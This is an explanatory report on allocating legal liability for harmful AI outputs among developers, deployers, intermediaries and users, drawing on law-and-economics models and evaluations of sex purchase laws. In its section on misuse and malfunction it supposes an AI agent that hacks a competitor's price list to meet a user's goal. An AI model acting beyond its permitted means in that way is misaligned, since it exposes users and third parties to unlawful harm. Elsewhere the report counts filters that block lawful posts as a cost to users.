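# Who should be liable for harmful AI outputs: developers, deployers, intermediaries or users

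## The AI value chain and what liability means at each point

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, and whoever is liable must pay for the harm or be punished for it. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a harmful output, such as a false accusation, dangerous medical advice or a fake nude photograph, several parties have usually contributed to it, and legislators and courts must decide which of them to hold liable. They can act against the company that built the system, the business that offered it to the public, the firms that hosted it or took payments for it, or the person who typed the request. Governments have faced much the same choice in the markets for drugs, sex and pirated films, where some laws target sellers and others target buyers, and researchers have evaluated some of those laws.

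In AI policy, the AI value chain is the sequence of parties between the building of a model and its output. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) lists data providers, compute providers, model developers, hosting services, model adapters and application developers among these parties. Most questions of liability concern four roles, namely developers, deployers, intermediaries and users.

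### Four roles behind one chatbot

Suppose a furniture shop has a chatbot on its website. The shop buys access to a language model, the trained software that composes the replies, from a large AI company and adds instructions so that the chatbot answers questions about sofas, delivery and refunds. The AI company is the model developer, which trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. The shop is the deployer because it uses the model in a service it controls. The cloud company that hosts the website and the firm that processes card payments are intermediaries. They neither build nor run the chatbot, but the shop could not offer it without them. App stores, search engines and model-sharing sites are also intermediaries. The customer who asks about a refund is the end user.

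Each party in the AI value chain knows only part of what can go wrong. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know the limitations of their models but not how customers will use the models, while deployers, often smaller and less technically able, adapt them for the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they want the system for but may know nothing of its flaws. With a shop's chatbot, the AI company knows that its model sometimes invents facts, and only it can retrain the model, but it has never read the shop's refund policy. The shop knows the policy, can test the chatbot before launch and can switch it off. The customer can compare the answer with the printed terms. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, observe that cloud companies, as intermediaries, already meter each client's use for billing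 and can withdraw access in real time. They do not ordinarily read the conversations, though, and there are privacy reasons for not wanting them to. Some risks arise only when different firms' components are combined, so no party can see them.

One firm can hold several of these roles. Google rents out cloud computing, trains models and runs its own chatbot, Gemini. Open-weight models, by contrast, have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. A person who runs one on a home computer is both deployer and end user, and the developer cannot shut it off. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore recommend that lawmakers base rules on the role a party plays in causing the harm, whatever else that party does.

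The EU AI Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A software firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model and sells it to shops is a "provider" under the Act, as is the company that trained the model. Reed and colleagues call this usage unhelpful because it leaves no separate name for the businesses between developer and user. A wider sense of "deployer", which covers both the software firm and the shop, suits a discussion of liability better. The shop's private customers are not deployers in either sense.

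The victim may hold none of these roles. If the chatbot told a customer that a named former employee was a thief, the victim would be the former employee, who never used the chatbot. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that those harmed by AI systems are often third parties, groups or society at large. Such people have no contract with anyone in the chain.

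### Criminal, civil and regulatory liability

Under criminal liability, the state prosecutes and a court can impose a fine or prison sentence. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, including intent for most serious offences. Civil liability is between private parties. The victim sues, the standard of proof is lower, and the usual remedy is money.

A civil claim may rest on a contract or on tort, the law of duties people owe each other regardless of any agreement. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published a statement on how both apply to unintended AI harms. According to *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes within the supply chain and negligence to govern many of the rest. This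 is an expert prediction, since few AI cases have reached the English courts.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the defendant must have owed a duty of care, fallen below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. If the furniture chatbot recommends a wall fixing that cannot hold the bookcase, and the bookcase falls on a child, the parties will argue in court about what a careful shop would have done, including whether anyone tested the chatbot on safety questions or read the complaints. Under strict liability, the victim need not prove carelessness. English law imposes it on producers of defective products, but the Taskforce thinks this covers AI only where it is part of a physical thing. A robot lawnmower that injures its owner would be covered, and a chatbot on a website probably would not.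 The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing that boundary. Where nobody was careless and no strict rule applies, the victim bears the loss.

The Taskforce sees developers of general-purpose models as less exposed to liability than careless users or the makers of narrow applications, because a developer can seldom foresee each use. A business that puts a chatbot on its website is more exposed. According to the interpretation of the Taskforce's statement in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the business is probably liable for what the chatbot tells customers, since a court would be likely to treat the chatbot's words as the business's own.

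A regulatory duty is an obligation to the state, which the state enforces, and breaking it need not give any victim a claim. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, requires the largest AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The Act creates no private right of action, so someone injured in an unreported incident would have to rely on ordinary tort law. The EU AI Act's *Recital 9* likewise preserves victims' existing rights to damages. A company can therefore comply with every regulatory duty and still lose a negligence case, or pay a large fine while its victims receive nothing.

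### Misuse and malfunction

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are broad effects such as job losses. Liability mostly concerns the first two. Malicious use is harm that the user intends, as when a fraudster gets the furniture chatbot to write scam emails. A malfunction causes harm that the user did not want, as when the chatbot invents a refund policy and the customer relies on it.

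The line is not always clear. A lawyer who files a brief with citations that an AI made up did not want them, but was careless not to check. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, make the problem harder. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. If a user asks for the cheapest supplier and the agent breaks into a competitor's price list, the user wanted the result but not the crime. That is a malfunction, unless the user knew what the agent was likely to do.

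English lawyers expect misuse of an AI system and harm from its autonomous actions to lead to different defendants. For misuse, the Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who is generally not liable for a stabbing because the attacker's own decision breaks the chain of causation. The comparison fails if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. When an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

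Criminal law can address misuse through supply-side criminalisation, which makes it a crime to make, sell or offer a thing, or demand-side criminalisation, which makes it a crime to buy, request, possess or use it. Some governments now use both for nudification tools, AI services that turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude.

Laws of this type raise the risk or price of getting something people want, so some buyers or sellers give up. Nobody wants an invented refund policy, so there is no demand for a law to discourage and no black market for it to move to. Punishing the customer who believed the chatbot would only deter people from using chatbots. Evidence from criminal markets therefore bears mainly on misuse. For malfunction, the closer parallels are defective products and professional negligence, where the usual question is which party can prevent the harm most cheaply.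 Some displacement is still possible with malfunction, because a costly safety rule could push customers towards a cheaper and worse chatbot.

### Harm, enforcement cost and displacement

Three yardsticks allow a comparison between laws as different as a ban on buying sex and a duty on AI developers.

Harm is the injury the law is meant to reduce. Researchers measure it through surveys of victims, hospital and death records, or counts of abusive images, choosing the source least affected by police activity. Data on AI harm are limited. Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents from three public databases, and 6,129 of them came from a monitor that groups news reports. Of the 1,901 incidents they could match to company filings, the companies themselves reported fewer than 2%. A rising count may therefore reflect more harm or only more news coverage.

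Enforcement takes police and regulators' time, courts and prisons, and it burdens people who did nothing wrong. These demands depend heavily on how many targets there are and how visible they are. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the penalty, so a law with a severe maximum sentence and no investigators may be cheap to run but ineffective.

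Displacement occurs when a banned activity moves to another place, seller, product or method. Evaluators look for it in prices, advertisements, web traffic or recorded harm where the law doesn't apply. It changes both the net reduction in harm and the cost of each harm prevented. Suppose a $60,000 operation removes 1,000 abusive images a month from one site, and 700 reappear on a rival site. The net reduction is 300 images, so the cost per image prevented that month is $200 rather than $60.

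Recorded arrests are a poor measure of harm, even though every police force counts them. The number of arrests is roughly the number of offences multiplied by the chance of arrest for each. If a law halves offences from 1,000 to 500 while the police raise that chance from 5% to 15%, arrests rise from 50 to 75 and the successful law looks like a failure. A new offence starts from zero arrests, so any arrests in the first year appear as an increase. Falling arrests are also ambiguous, because the police may have lost interest or offenders may have learned to hide.

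### Estimating what would have happened without the law

The simplest evaluation compares harm before and after a law, but it gives the wrong answer if something else that affects harm changed at the same time. Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that the law did not apply to. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) briefly describes the textbook case, in which economists compared employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. The estimated effect is the change where the law applies minus the change in the comparison group. If harm falls from 100 to 80 where the law applies and from 100 to 95 next door, the estimated effect is a fall of 15, not 20. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that harm would have changed by the same amount in both places without the law.

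Synthetic control is useful when no single neighbouring place is a good enough comparison. Researchers take a weighted average of several unaffected places, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracks the affected place before the law. They then treat the gap that opens afterwards as the law's effect. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) describes an early application that compared the Basque region with a weighted average of other Spanish regions. A close match beforehand is encouraging, but it cannot prove that the match would have continued without the law.

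Displacement can invalidate either method. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) warns that an untreated neighbour may be affected by a policy's spillover. Suppose harm falls from 100 to 80 where the law applies because 20 units have moved next door, where harm rises from 100 to 120. Difference-in-differences then gives a reduction of 40, although total harm has not changed. A study that compares a place with a ban only to its nearest neighbour can therefore report the largest reduction where the ban did not reduce total harm.

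### How AI differs from a market in drugs or sex

Software costs almost nothing to copy. When police seize a shipment of heroin, somebody must produce more to replace it, but deleting one copy of an open-weight model leaves every other copy working. Sellers of software are also often abroad. A street dealer has to be near the customer, but a nudification website can serve a city whose police have no power over its owner, and the owner can reopen under another name. Both facts suggest more displacement than in physical markets, at least under laws that target suppliers.

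The same AI product also has many lawful uses. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a model that can write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, can also draft legitimate marketing copy. Banning a drug deprives its users of that drug, but banning a general-purpose model would take a working tool from a very large number of people who had harmed nobody. The burden on lawful users therefore matters more in any judgement about AI, and a law against a specific act or a single-purpose tool is easier to defend than one against the underlying model.

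Enforcement is easier for AI than for a drug market in some ways, because the most capable models need a great deal of computing power and a handful of companies run most of them as online services. Those companies can keep records of what each account requested and refuse a request before any harm occurs. The authorities have neither advantage when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

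## How economists decide who should pay for a harm

Economists who study liability look for the rule that minimizes the sum of the damage that still occurs, the money and effort people spend on preventing harm, and the value of any lawful activity they give up as a result. In this accounting, a payment from a defendant to a victim only moves a loss from one person to another, but the prospect of paying matters because it changes what people do beforehand. Fairness is a separate question, and a law that compensates victims well may still prevent few harms.

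### Deterrence and the least-cost avoider

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to an article on crime and punishment that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker's offenders weigh what they stand to gain against the penalty they expect. They commit the offence if

g > p × F

where g is the gain, p is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the penalty. Someone who expects to make 50 from a scam will ignore a fine of 400 if the chance of having to pay it is one in ten, because the expected fine is only 40. Doubling either the chance or the fine raises the expected fine to 80 and makes the scam a bad bet. The formula gives the two changes equal weight, although certainty counts for more in practice.

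A penalty equal to the harm is too small if some offenders escape paying. If an offence does $100 of damage and only one offender in four pays, the penalty has to be $400 for offenders to pay $100 on average.

In a 1970 book on the cost of accidents, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, now known as the least-cost avoider. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, apply this rule to sexual deepfakes on social media. A malicious user can refrain from uploading one at no cost, whereas the platform has to pay for software or staff to find and remove it, so under the rule the user should be liable. When an AI system malfunctions, the rule often makes the business liable instead, because a shop can correct what its chatbot says about refunds once, while every customer would have to check it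 separately.

### When two parties can both take care

Picking one least-cost avoider is awkward when two parties can each reduce the risk cheaply. Suppose an AI service drafts posts that its users publish, and a false statement about a real person causes that person 100 in damage. The developer can spend 4 per user per year on a filter that catches many such statements. The user can check drafts before posting them, which takes time worth 3 a year.

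| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of harm in a year | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| User checks | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Filter | 4 | 8% | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 7 | 2% | 2 | 9 |

If only one party could act, the developer would be the better choice, by a margin of 1. The best outcome needs both.

When one party bears the whole loss, the other has too little reason to take care. If the developer has to pay for every harm, whatever care it took, it buys the filter, because spending 4 saves it 12 in expected damages. The user owes nothing either way and doesn't check, so the total cost is 12. If the user alone has to pay and cannot tell whether the service has a filter, the user checks but the developer doesn't buy the filter, and the total cost is 13.

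A negligence rule can lead both the developer and the user to take care. Under such a rule, the developer is liable only if it failed to install the filter, and the user bears any other loss. The developer buys the filter because doing so frees it from liability. The user spends 3 on checking because that cuts the expected bill from 8 to 2. The total cost, including the filter, is 9. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that the incentive to take care is so strong under negligence because proper care removes liability entirely, while under strict liability it only makes having to pay less likely.

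For this to work, the court must know, among other things, what the filter costs and how much it catches. Splitting the loss is another way to give both parties a reason to take care. Several legal rules do this, and there is a formal model of the split between AI developers and operators.

### Defendants who cannot pay

Every rule so far depends on the liable party being able to pay for the harm. Shavell observed that a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, and so will behave as though the damage were $30,000. People in that position, called judgment-proof, take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. Shavell also gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

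In the example of the AI drafting service, suppose the filter is in place and a user's entire savings are 20. Checking drafts lowers the chance of harm by six percentage points, which saves this user 1.2 on average but costs 3, so the user will not check. Under strict liability, a user needs more than 50 to lose before checking is worth the cost. Under negligence, where careful users owe nothing, the threshold falls to 37.5, because checking removes the whole 8% chance of paying. This is why Shavell thinks insolvency does less damage under negligence than under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan dispute this as a general claim in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. They found cases where negligence does worse than strict liability, or no better.

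People with little to lose have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Shavell showed that people below a certain level of wealth will rationally buy none. Those who do buy it may become less careful, unless the insurer can see what they do and price the policy accordingly. An insurer could probably verify that an AI company had installed a filter, but it could hardly know whether a user reads drafts before posting them. Governments can also require people to hold minimum assets or insurance before they take up a dangerous activity (Shavell 2005), which also makes victims more likely to be compensated.

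### When a manufacturer should pay for what its customers do

If a user cannot pay for a harm, the obvious alternative is to make the company that supplied the tool pay. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines when this makes sense. Its main example is guns, but the reasoning also applies to AI misuse. In the model, manufacturers compete on price and safety. Customers see both, decide how much to buy, and then decide how carefully to use the product. The victims are third parties who cannot protect themselves.

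Customers who can pay for all the harm they cause should be solely liable for it. They will be careful, and they will pay extra for a safer product because it lowers their expected damages. A solvent user of the drafting service who already checks drafts would pay 4 for the filter, since it cuts expected damages from 10 to 2. Developers would compete to provide it, and the total cost would be 9 without any developer liability. The price plus the user's expected damages equals the service's full cost to society, so nobody who values the service at less than that will use it.

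The result does not hold for a user who has only 20. This user does not check drafts and will not pay 4 for a filter that would save them just 2.4 in expected damages. Developers therefore sell the version without a filter, and the total cost is 20. Hay and Spier propose residual manufacturer liability, under which the customer pays as much of the damages as they can and the manufacturer pays the rest, which here is 80. The developer then expects to pay 16 per user without the filter and 6.4 with it, so it installs the filter. The price rises to 10.4, which covers the filter and the developer's expected damages. The user also expects to pay 1.6 in damages directly, so they bear 12 in total, the full social cost of the filtered service. The user still does not check drafts, but Hay and Spier proved that, when customers are alike, no other strict liability rule does better.

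The case for making the manufacturer pay weakens when customers differ, as they usually do. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 buyers, 99 harm nobody and value the product at $12.99. One causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01, and nobody has the money to pay damages. If the manufacturer is not liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys, for a total gain of $296.02 after subtracting production costs and the harm. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to charge $13 to cover the average harm, one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. They stop buying, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful buyer is left, so the harm is still $300 but the total gain falls to one cent.

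Residual liability therefore does better than customer liability if dangerous customers are more likely than harmless ones to stop buying when the price rises. People who would try a nudification tool out of curiosity may be that sensitive to price, but professional fraudsters probably are not. If a tool has almost no lawful users, a higher price also drives away few harmless customers.

Differences in customers' wealth cause another distortion. If a manufacturer cannot tell which customers are solvent, it has to charge everyone a price that covers the damages insolvent customers leave unpaid. Solvent customers would then pay for liability twice, in the price and again when they harmed someone. Competing manufacturers therefore attract them by adding safety features that cost more than they are worth. To limit this distortion, Hay and Spier prefer to hold only customers liable when few are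 insolvent, and to hold the manufacturer liable as well when many are. The distortion disappears if sellers can tell the two groups apart. An AI company can do so at least roughly if it signs contracts with large businesses and sells subscriptions to anonymous individuals.

Hay and Spier left out the cost of litigation, and they concede that the unpaid share of the damages must be large enough to justify it. Taxes on dangerous products would be cheaper to run and could bring sales down to the right level, but a tax that is the same for safe and unsafe designs gives manufacturers no reason to improve them. They also left open how far responsibility should extend. The bomb that destroyed the Oklahoma City Federal Building and killed 168 people was made of fertiliser and diesel fuel and carried in a rented truck. The fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck rental firm could each have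 prevented the attack by refusing a customer, but only by turning away a great many farmers and drivers as well.

### Gatekeepers and platforms

A gatekeeper is a party that can stop someone else's wrongdoing by withholding something the wrongdoer needs, as an accountant can by refusing to sign false accounts. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) gives four conditions for when the law should hold such a party liable. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer must be unable to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reason of its own to stop the misconduct. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to stop it reliably, even if wrongdoers would rather use someone else. Fourth, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

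Reliability is the hardest of these conditions to meet for AI. A developer can refuse to make a fake nude, but this does not prevent the harm if the user gets the picture from another app. Gatekeeper liability works best where every route to the harm passes through a few firms.

Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that gatekeepers such as law firms, banks and accountants also depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to police, and that they may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing fraud. When several of them serve one client, each may skip checks that it expects another to do. Tuch considers gatekeeper liability justified only where, combined with penalties on the wrongdoers, it deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, and thinks this very hard to establish. If gatekeepers receive immunity for reporting suspicious clients,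 narrow immunity makes reporting a burden with little benefit, while broad immunity gives them less reason to keep checking once they have reported.

Online platforms have a further conflict of interest because they make money from bad actors. Spier and Van Loo note that fraudulent advertisers pay fees and that viral deepfakes keep other users watching. A platform has some reason to protect its own users, who may leave, but hardly any to protect bystanders who never joined. Spier and Van Loo therefore think the case for platform liability is strongest when the victims are bystanders, as they are with most sexual deepfakes. In their view, the concern that liability will discourage useful services should influence the amount of damages and the choice between fault and strict liability, but it does not justify immunity.

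*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) formally models part of this argument. A platform charges firms for access to its users. Some firms are safe and others are harmful, and the platform must pay for audits to tell them apart. If harmful firms can pay for most of the damage they do, platform liability is unnecessary. If they can pay a moderate amount, liability leads the platform to raise its price until they drop out. If they can pay little or nothing, they are willing to pay more for access than safe firms are, so a higher price would drive out the safe firms instead. The platform then has to audit to remove the harmful firms, and it has no reason to do so unless it is liable.

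Making a platform liable for all of the remaining harm can still be too much. Suppose each dealing between a harmful firm and a user is worth 12 to the firm and has a one-in-five chance of causing a loss of 100, for an expected harm of 20. Blocking the dealing is then worth 8 to society. The harmful firms have no assets, and the platform charges 8 per dealing. If the platform must pay the full 100, blocking the dealing saves it 20 in expected damages and loses it 8 in fees, a net gain of 12. It will spend too much on finding harmful firms because it ignores what those firms lose. Damages of 80 would reduce its gain from blocking to 8, the same as society's.

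The same reasoning applies to a filter that blocks lawful uses. Suppose the drafting service's filter also stops accurate and legitimate posts that are worth 10 a year to each user. Counting that loss, the filter costs 14. The total cost is still 13 with checking alone, but it is 22 with the filter alone and 19 with both. If users can pay, they should be liable rather than the developer, because they will then check their drafts and choose the unfiltered service.

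If users have no money, the choice is between no filter, at a total cost of 20, and the filter, at 22, so no filter is slightly better. A developer that has to pay all the damages will install the filter anyway unless it would lose more than 8 in revenue, since the filter costs 4 and saves 12 in damages. A free service may lose very little revenue when it frustrates its users. One remedy is to lower the damages. If blocking lawful posts costs the developer 5 in revenue, it will leave the filter out as long as damages are below 75. The other remedy is a negligence rule under which the court counts the blocked posts as part of the filter's cost, and so doesn't find the developer careless for leaving it out. But the developer then pays for none of the harm, so the price of the service falls below its true cost and too many people use it.

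### Illegal goods and the response to price

Liability and criminal penalties both raise the cost of supplying something. Becker returned to the subject with two co-authors to ask what this does to a market in goods that buyers want badly. According to Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, the answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. Sellers in their model compete, so the costs that enforcement imposes on them, including the loss of confiscated goods and the risk of prison, end up in the price. If c is the cost per unit and e the elasticity, a negative number, then for small changes

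% change in sellers' revenue = (1 + e) × % change in c

Suppose a market sells 100 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 1,000, and enforcement raises costs, and therefore the price, by 10%. With a demand elasticity of −1.5, sales fall to 85 units and revenue to 935. With an elasticity of −0.5, sales fall to 95 units and revenue rises to 1,045. Enforcement reduces consumption in both cases, but in the second it draws more money and labour into the illegal trade. Sellers who avoid arrest do especially well, because the higher price compensates them for a punishment they never receive.

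Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs centre on about −0.5, although they vary widely and there is little reliable data on prices and quantities. At that elasticity, reducing consumption by one unit deprives the buyer of something they valued at its price and raises spending on supply by the same amount. Becker and colleagues therefore conclude that a war on drugs can be worthwhile only if the harm that drug use does to others is more than twice its value to users. That threshold excludes the cost of police and prisons, which would raise it further.

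In the same model, punishing buyers reduces sellers' revenue, whereas punishing sellers would raise it. Suppose the law adds 1 to the buyer's cost through the risk of punishment or the trouble of finding a seller, and does nothing to sellers' costs. Buyers again purchase 95 units at an elasticity of −0.5, but they pay sellers only 10 each, so revenue falls to 950. This advantage has to be weighed against the cost of pursuing buyers, who usually far outnumber sellers and many of whom will be hard to find.

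The drug model only partly fits AI, because software costs almost nothing to copy and a person running an open-weight model has no seller whose costs the police could raise. Enforcement can still make a tool harder to find or use, which works like a penalty on buyers because it adds to their trouble without adding to anyone's revenue.

Becker and colleagues also found that taxing a legal product can reduce consumption more than banning it, provided the state punishes untaxed sellers enough to keep the legal product cheaper than theirs. Costly safety rules for lawful AI services would probably need similar enforcement against providers that evade them.

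### When the assumptions fail

Most of these results rely on people knowing the risks. Hay and Spier's solvent customers pay for safety because they can see it, but someone choosing between two chatbots can't easily learn how often each invents a fact. Hua and Spier studied shopping platforms whose customers consider only a fraction of the possible harm. If customers consider all of it and can observe what the platform does about safety, liability makes no difference, because unsafe platforms lose revenue anyway. If customers ignore the harm completely, the platform's incentives are as poor as when the victims are bystanders. Customers' knowledge of the risks matters most for malfunction, where the user is often the victim. This suggests that publishing accurate error rates would create some of the same incentive for safety as liability.

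The victim must also be able to trace the harm to someone. If victims can identify a solvent user only one time in four, that user expects to pay 25 for a harm of 100 and has no more reason to take care than a user with only 25 in the bank. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who disappear from those who cannot pay. Raising damages to 400 would restore the incentive for a defendant who is rich but hard to find, but would do nothing for one with savings of 25. Many people who misuse AI are both anonymous and short of money. It may be more useful to make them easier to identify, for instance through AI companies' account records, and to rely on penalties other than money.

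The case for moving liability up the chain depends on someone further up being able to pay. A large AI company can pay for most individual harms, but the operator of a small nudification site may have no more money than its users, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt almost any developer, like the utility in Shavell's example. A developer that gives away an open-weight model also can't include the expected damages in its price.

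Even when risks are known and defendants are solvent, it is uncertain how strongly firms respond to liability. Spier and Van Loo acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether product liability makes products safer. A well-known study of many industries by the legal scholar George Priest found no connection between the growth of product liability lawsuits and accident rates.

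## Making the buyer the criminal: sex purchase laws

In the illegal market that Becker and colleagues modelled, punishing buyers reduces consumption without enriching the sellers who remain. On January 1, 1999, Sweden became the first country to make buying sex a crime while leaving it legal to sell. Others followed, including Norway and Iceland in 2009, Canada in 2014, Northern Ireland in 2015 and France in 2016, according to the Scottish Government's *Evidence assessment of the impacts of the criminalisation*. Ireland passed its own law in 2017. Supporters call this approach the Nordic Model or the Equality Model. Sweden and Ireland also punish pimps and brothel-keepers, so it is not always clear which offence changed the market.

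Swedish legislators considered prostitution harmful to the people who sell sex and incompatible with equality between men and women. Norway's main aim was to reduce human trafficking, the recruiting or moving of people by force or deceit to exploit them. Legislators in Northern Ireland were also concerned about trafficking.

### From the buyer's risk to less trafficking

Sex purchase laws are supposed to work by making prostitution and trafficking less profitable. A man who risks a fine or his family finding out buys sex less often. With fewer buyers, sellers and pimps earn less, and traffickers who expect smaller profits bring in fewer victims. Over the years, people may also come to see buying sex as wrong, so that fewer men consider it.

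Each step can fail. Buyers may not know about the law, or may think nobody will catch them. Those who do worry may book online instead of approaching someone in the street. Sellers who badly need the money may accept lower prices and more dangerous customers rather than stop. Voluntary sellers with other ways to earn a living may leave first, so trafficked people become a larger share of those who remain. The police may also record fewer victims only because they have lost contact with the people who could report them.

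### The size of the market

An inquiry led by the jurist Anna Skarhed evaluated Sweden's ban on buying sex after ten years (Swedish government, 2010). It took as given that buying sex would remain a crime, so repeal was never an option. It concluded that street prostitution had halved since 1999 and that the ban was the direct cause. It compared Sweden with Norway and Denmark. The three capitals had about the same amount of street prostitution before the ban, but by 2008 the estimates for Norway and Denmark were each about three times the Swedish one.

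Sellers moving abroad could explain some of that gap, since each one who left Sweden for Norway or Denmark would have lowered the Swedish count and raised the other country's. The Swedish police told the inquiry that the ban discourages traffickers from setting up in Sweden, but those traffickers may have set up in Oslo or Copenhagen instead.

Norway's Ministry of Justice commissioned a second test, of the country's own ban, from the consultancy Vista Analyse. *Evaluation of Norwegian legislation criminalising the buying of sexual services* was published in 2014. Field counts by Pro Sentret, a support service for sellers, showed that Oslo's street market had settled at 40–65% of its earlier size. The indoor market was estimated to have shrunk by 10–20%, but that figure was far less certain because sellers moved between cities and often posted several advertisements each. Vista Analyse also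 estimated that without the ban the whole market would have been 15% larger than in 2008 and 45% larger than it actually was, which implies that it had shrunk by about 21% since 2008. The ban's estimated effect therefore equals about 36% of the 2008 market, but 15 of those 36 percentage points are predicted growth that nobody could observe. Vista Analyse expected that growth because the financial crisis had hurt the rest of Europe more than Norway. The number of sellers in Norway had also risen sharply in 2008, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

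According to News in English's *Anti-prostitution law 'seems to be working'*, several researchers and politicians doubted the Norwegian result, including the party that then ran the Ministry of Justice. Skilbrei and Brunovskis (2014) also considered the evaluation inconclusive, in *The evaluation of the Sex Purchase Act brings us no closer to a conclusion*.

In Northern Ireland, Graham Ellison and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast carried out the official evaluation, *A review of the criminalisation of the payment for sexual services* (2019). Using data from a popular advertising website, they reported that demand increased between June 2015 and December 2018. Street prostitution had declined, but it was already rare. A support worker estimated that 5–10 women were selling sex on the street, down from about 20 in 2014. *A Reanalysis of the Equality Model in Northern Ireland* (2024),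 by Nordic Model Now, a campaign group that supports the ban, argues that the researchers sorted the website's data into unbalanced groups from before and after the law, which inflated the later count. If so, the evidence of growth disappears, but that would not show that demand fell.

In 2018 Hélène Le Bail and colleagues published a study of France based on 70 interviews with sellers, 24 with grassroots organisations, workshops with another 38 people and a survey of 583 people. Most interviewees had noticed fewer clients, according to the Scottish Government's *Challenging demand for prostitution*. Most organisations had not seen a fall in the number of sellers they supported. The main exceptions were around Perpignan and in the neighbouring Aude, where enforcement was especially strict. Vista Analyse also found clear falls in Norway wherever the police targeted the market. Both findings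 suggest that a ban reduces the number of sellers where the police enforce it heavily, though some may have moved to the next town.

Ireland's Department of Justice published its official evaluation of the law, *Review of the Operation of Section 7A*, in March 2025. The review drew on official statistics, a survey open to anyone, 199 written submissions and interviews, so it could not estimate the size of the market. The Department concluded that the law had made "meaningful progress", although only 6% of the submissions said it had achieved its objectives. The police unit that investigates organised prostitution supports the law but told the Department that the number of sellers did not appear to have fallen.

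### Whether buyers stopped

In Swedish surveys, the share of men who said they had ever paid for sex fell from 13% in 1996 to about 8% in 2008. *The Swedish Sex Purchase Act* (Holmström and Skilbrei, 2017), a review of the research, treats this as weak evidence of deterrence, because a man who paid for sex in 1990 should still answer yes in 2008. The share can therefore fall only slowly, as older men leave the population and younger ones enter it. Criminologists at Stockholm University considered such a rapid fall unlikely if both surveys were representative. Men may have been less willing to admit to something that had become a crime. The political scientist Max Waltman replied that the answers were anonymous and that surveys about other crimes are acceptably reliable.

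Ellison and colleagues surveyed 1,276 male sex buyers, 193 of them in Northern Ireland and the rest in the Republic of Ireland, where the ban was newer. The Scottish Government reports the men's answers, some of which come from fewer respondents.

| Answer | Northern Ireland | Republic of Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| The law has not changed how often I buy | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| The law is likely to dissuade me | 11.6% | 10.8% |
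| I did not know the law had changed | 27.9% | 23.7% |
| Buying is about as easy as before | 75.9% | 83.1% |
| I have never had contact with the police about buying | 97.5% | 92.4% |

The researchers found these men through escort and adult-service websites. Men who had stopped buying because of the law would have had little reason to visit those sites, so the survey probably understates deterrence. It is better evidence about men who kept buying. In Northern Ireland, more than a quarter of them had not heard of the law. A survey of 446 buyers before the Northern Irish law took effect has less of that problem, and only 7% said they would stop. But answers to a hypothetical question are also an unreliable guide to behaviour, and the researchers doubted that the sample was representative.

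Swedish police told the inquiry that buyers worried more about family and acquaintances finding out than about the penalty. In a 2018 study of 29 Swedish buyers, some said the ban had increased their shame and fear of exposure, while others said it made buying more exciting.

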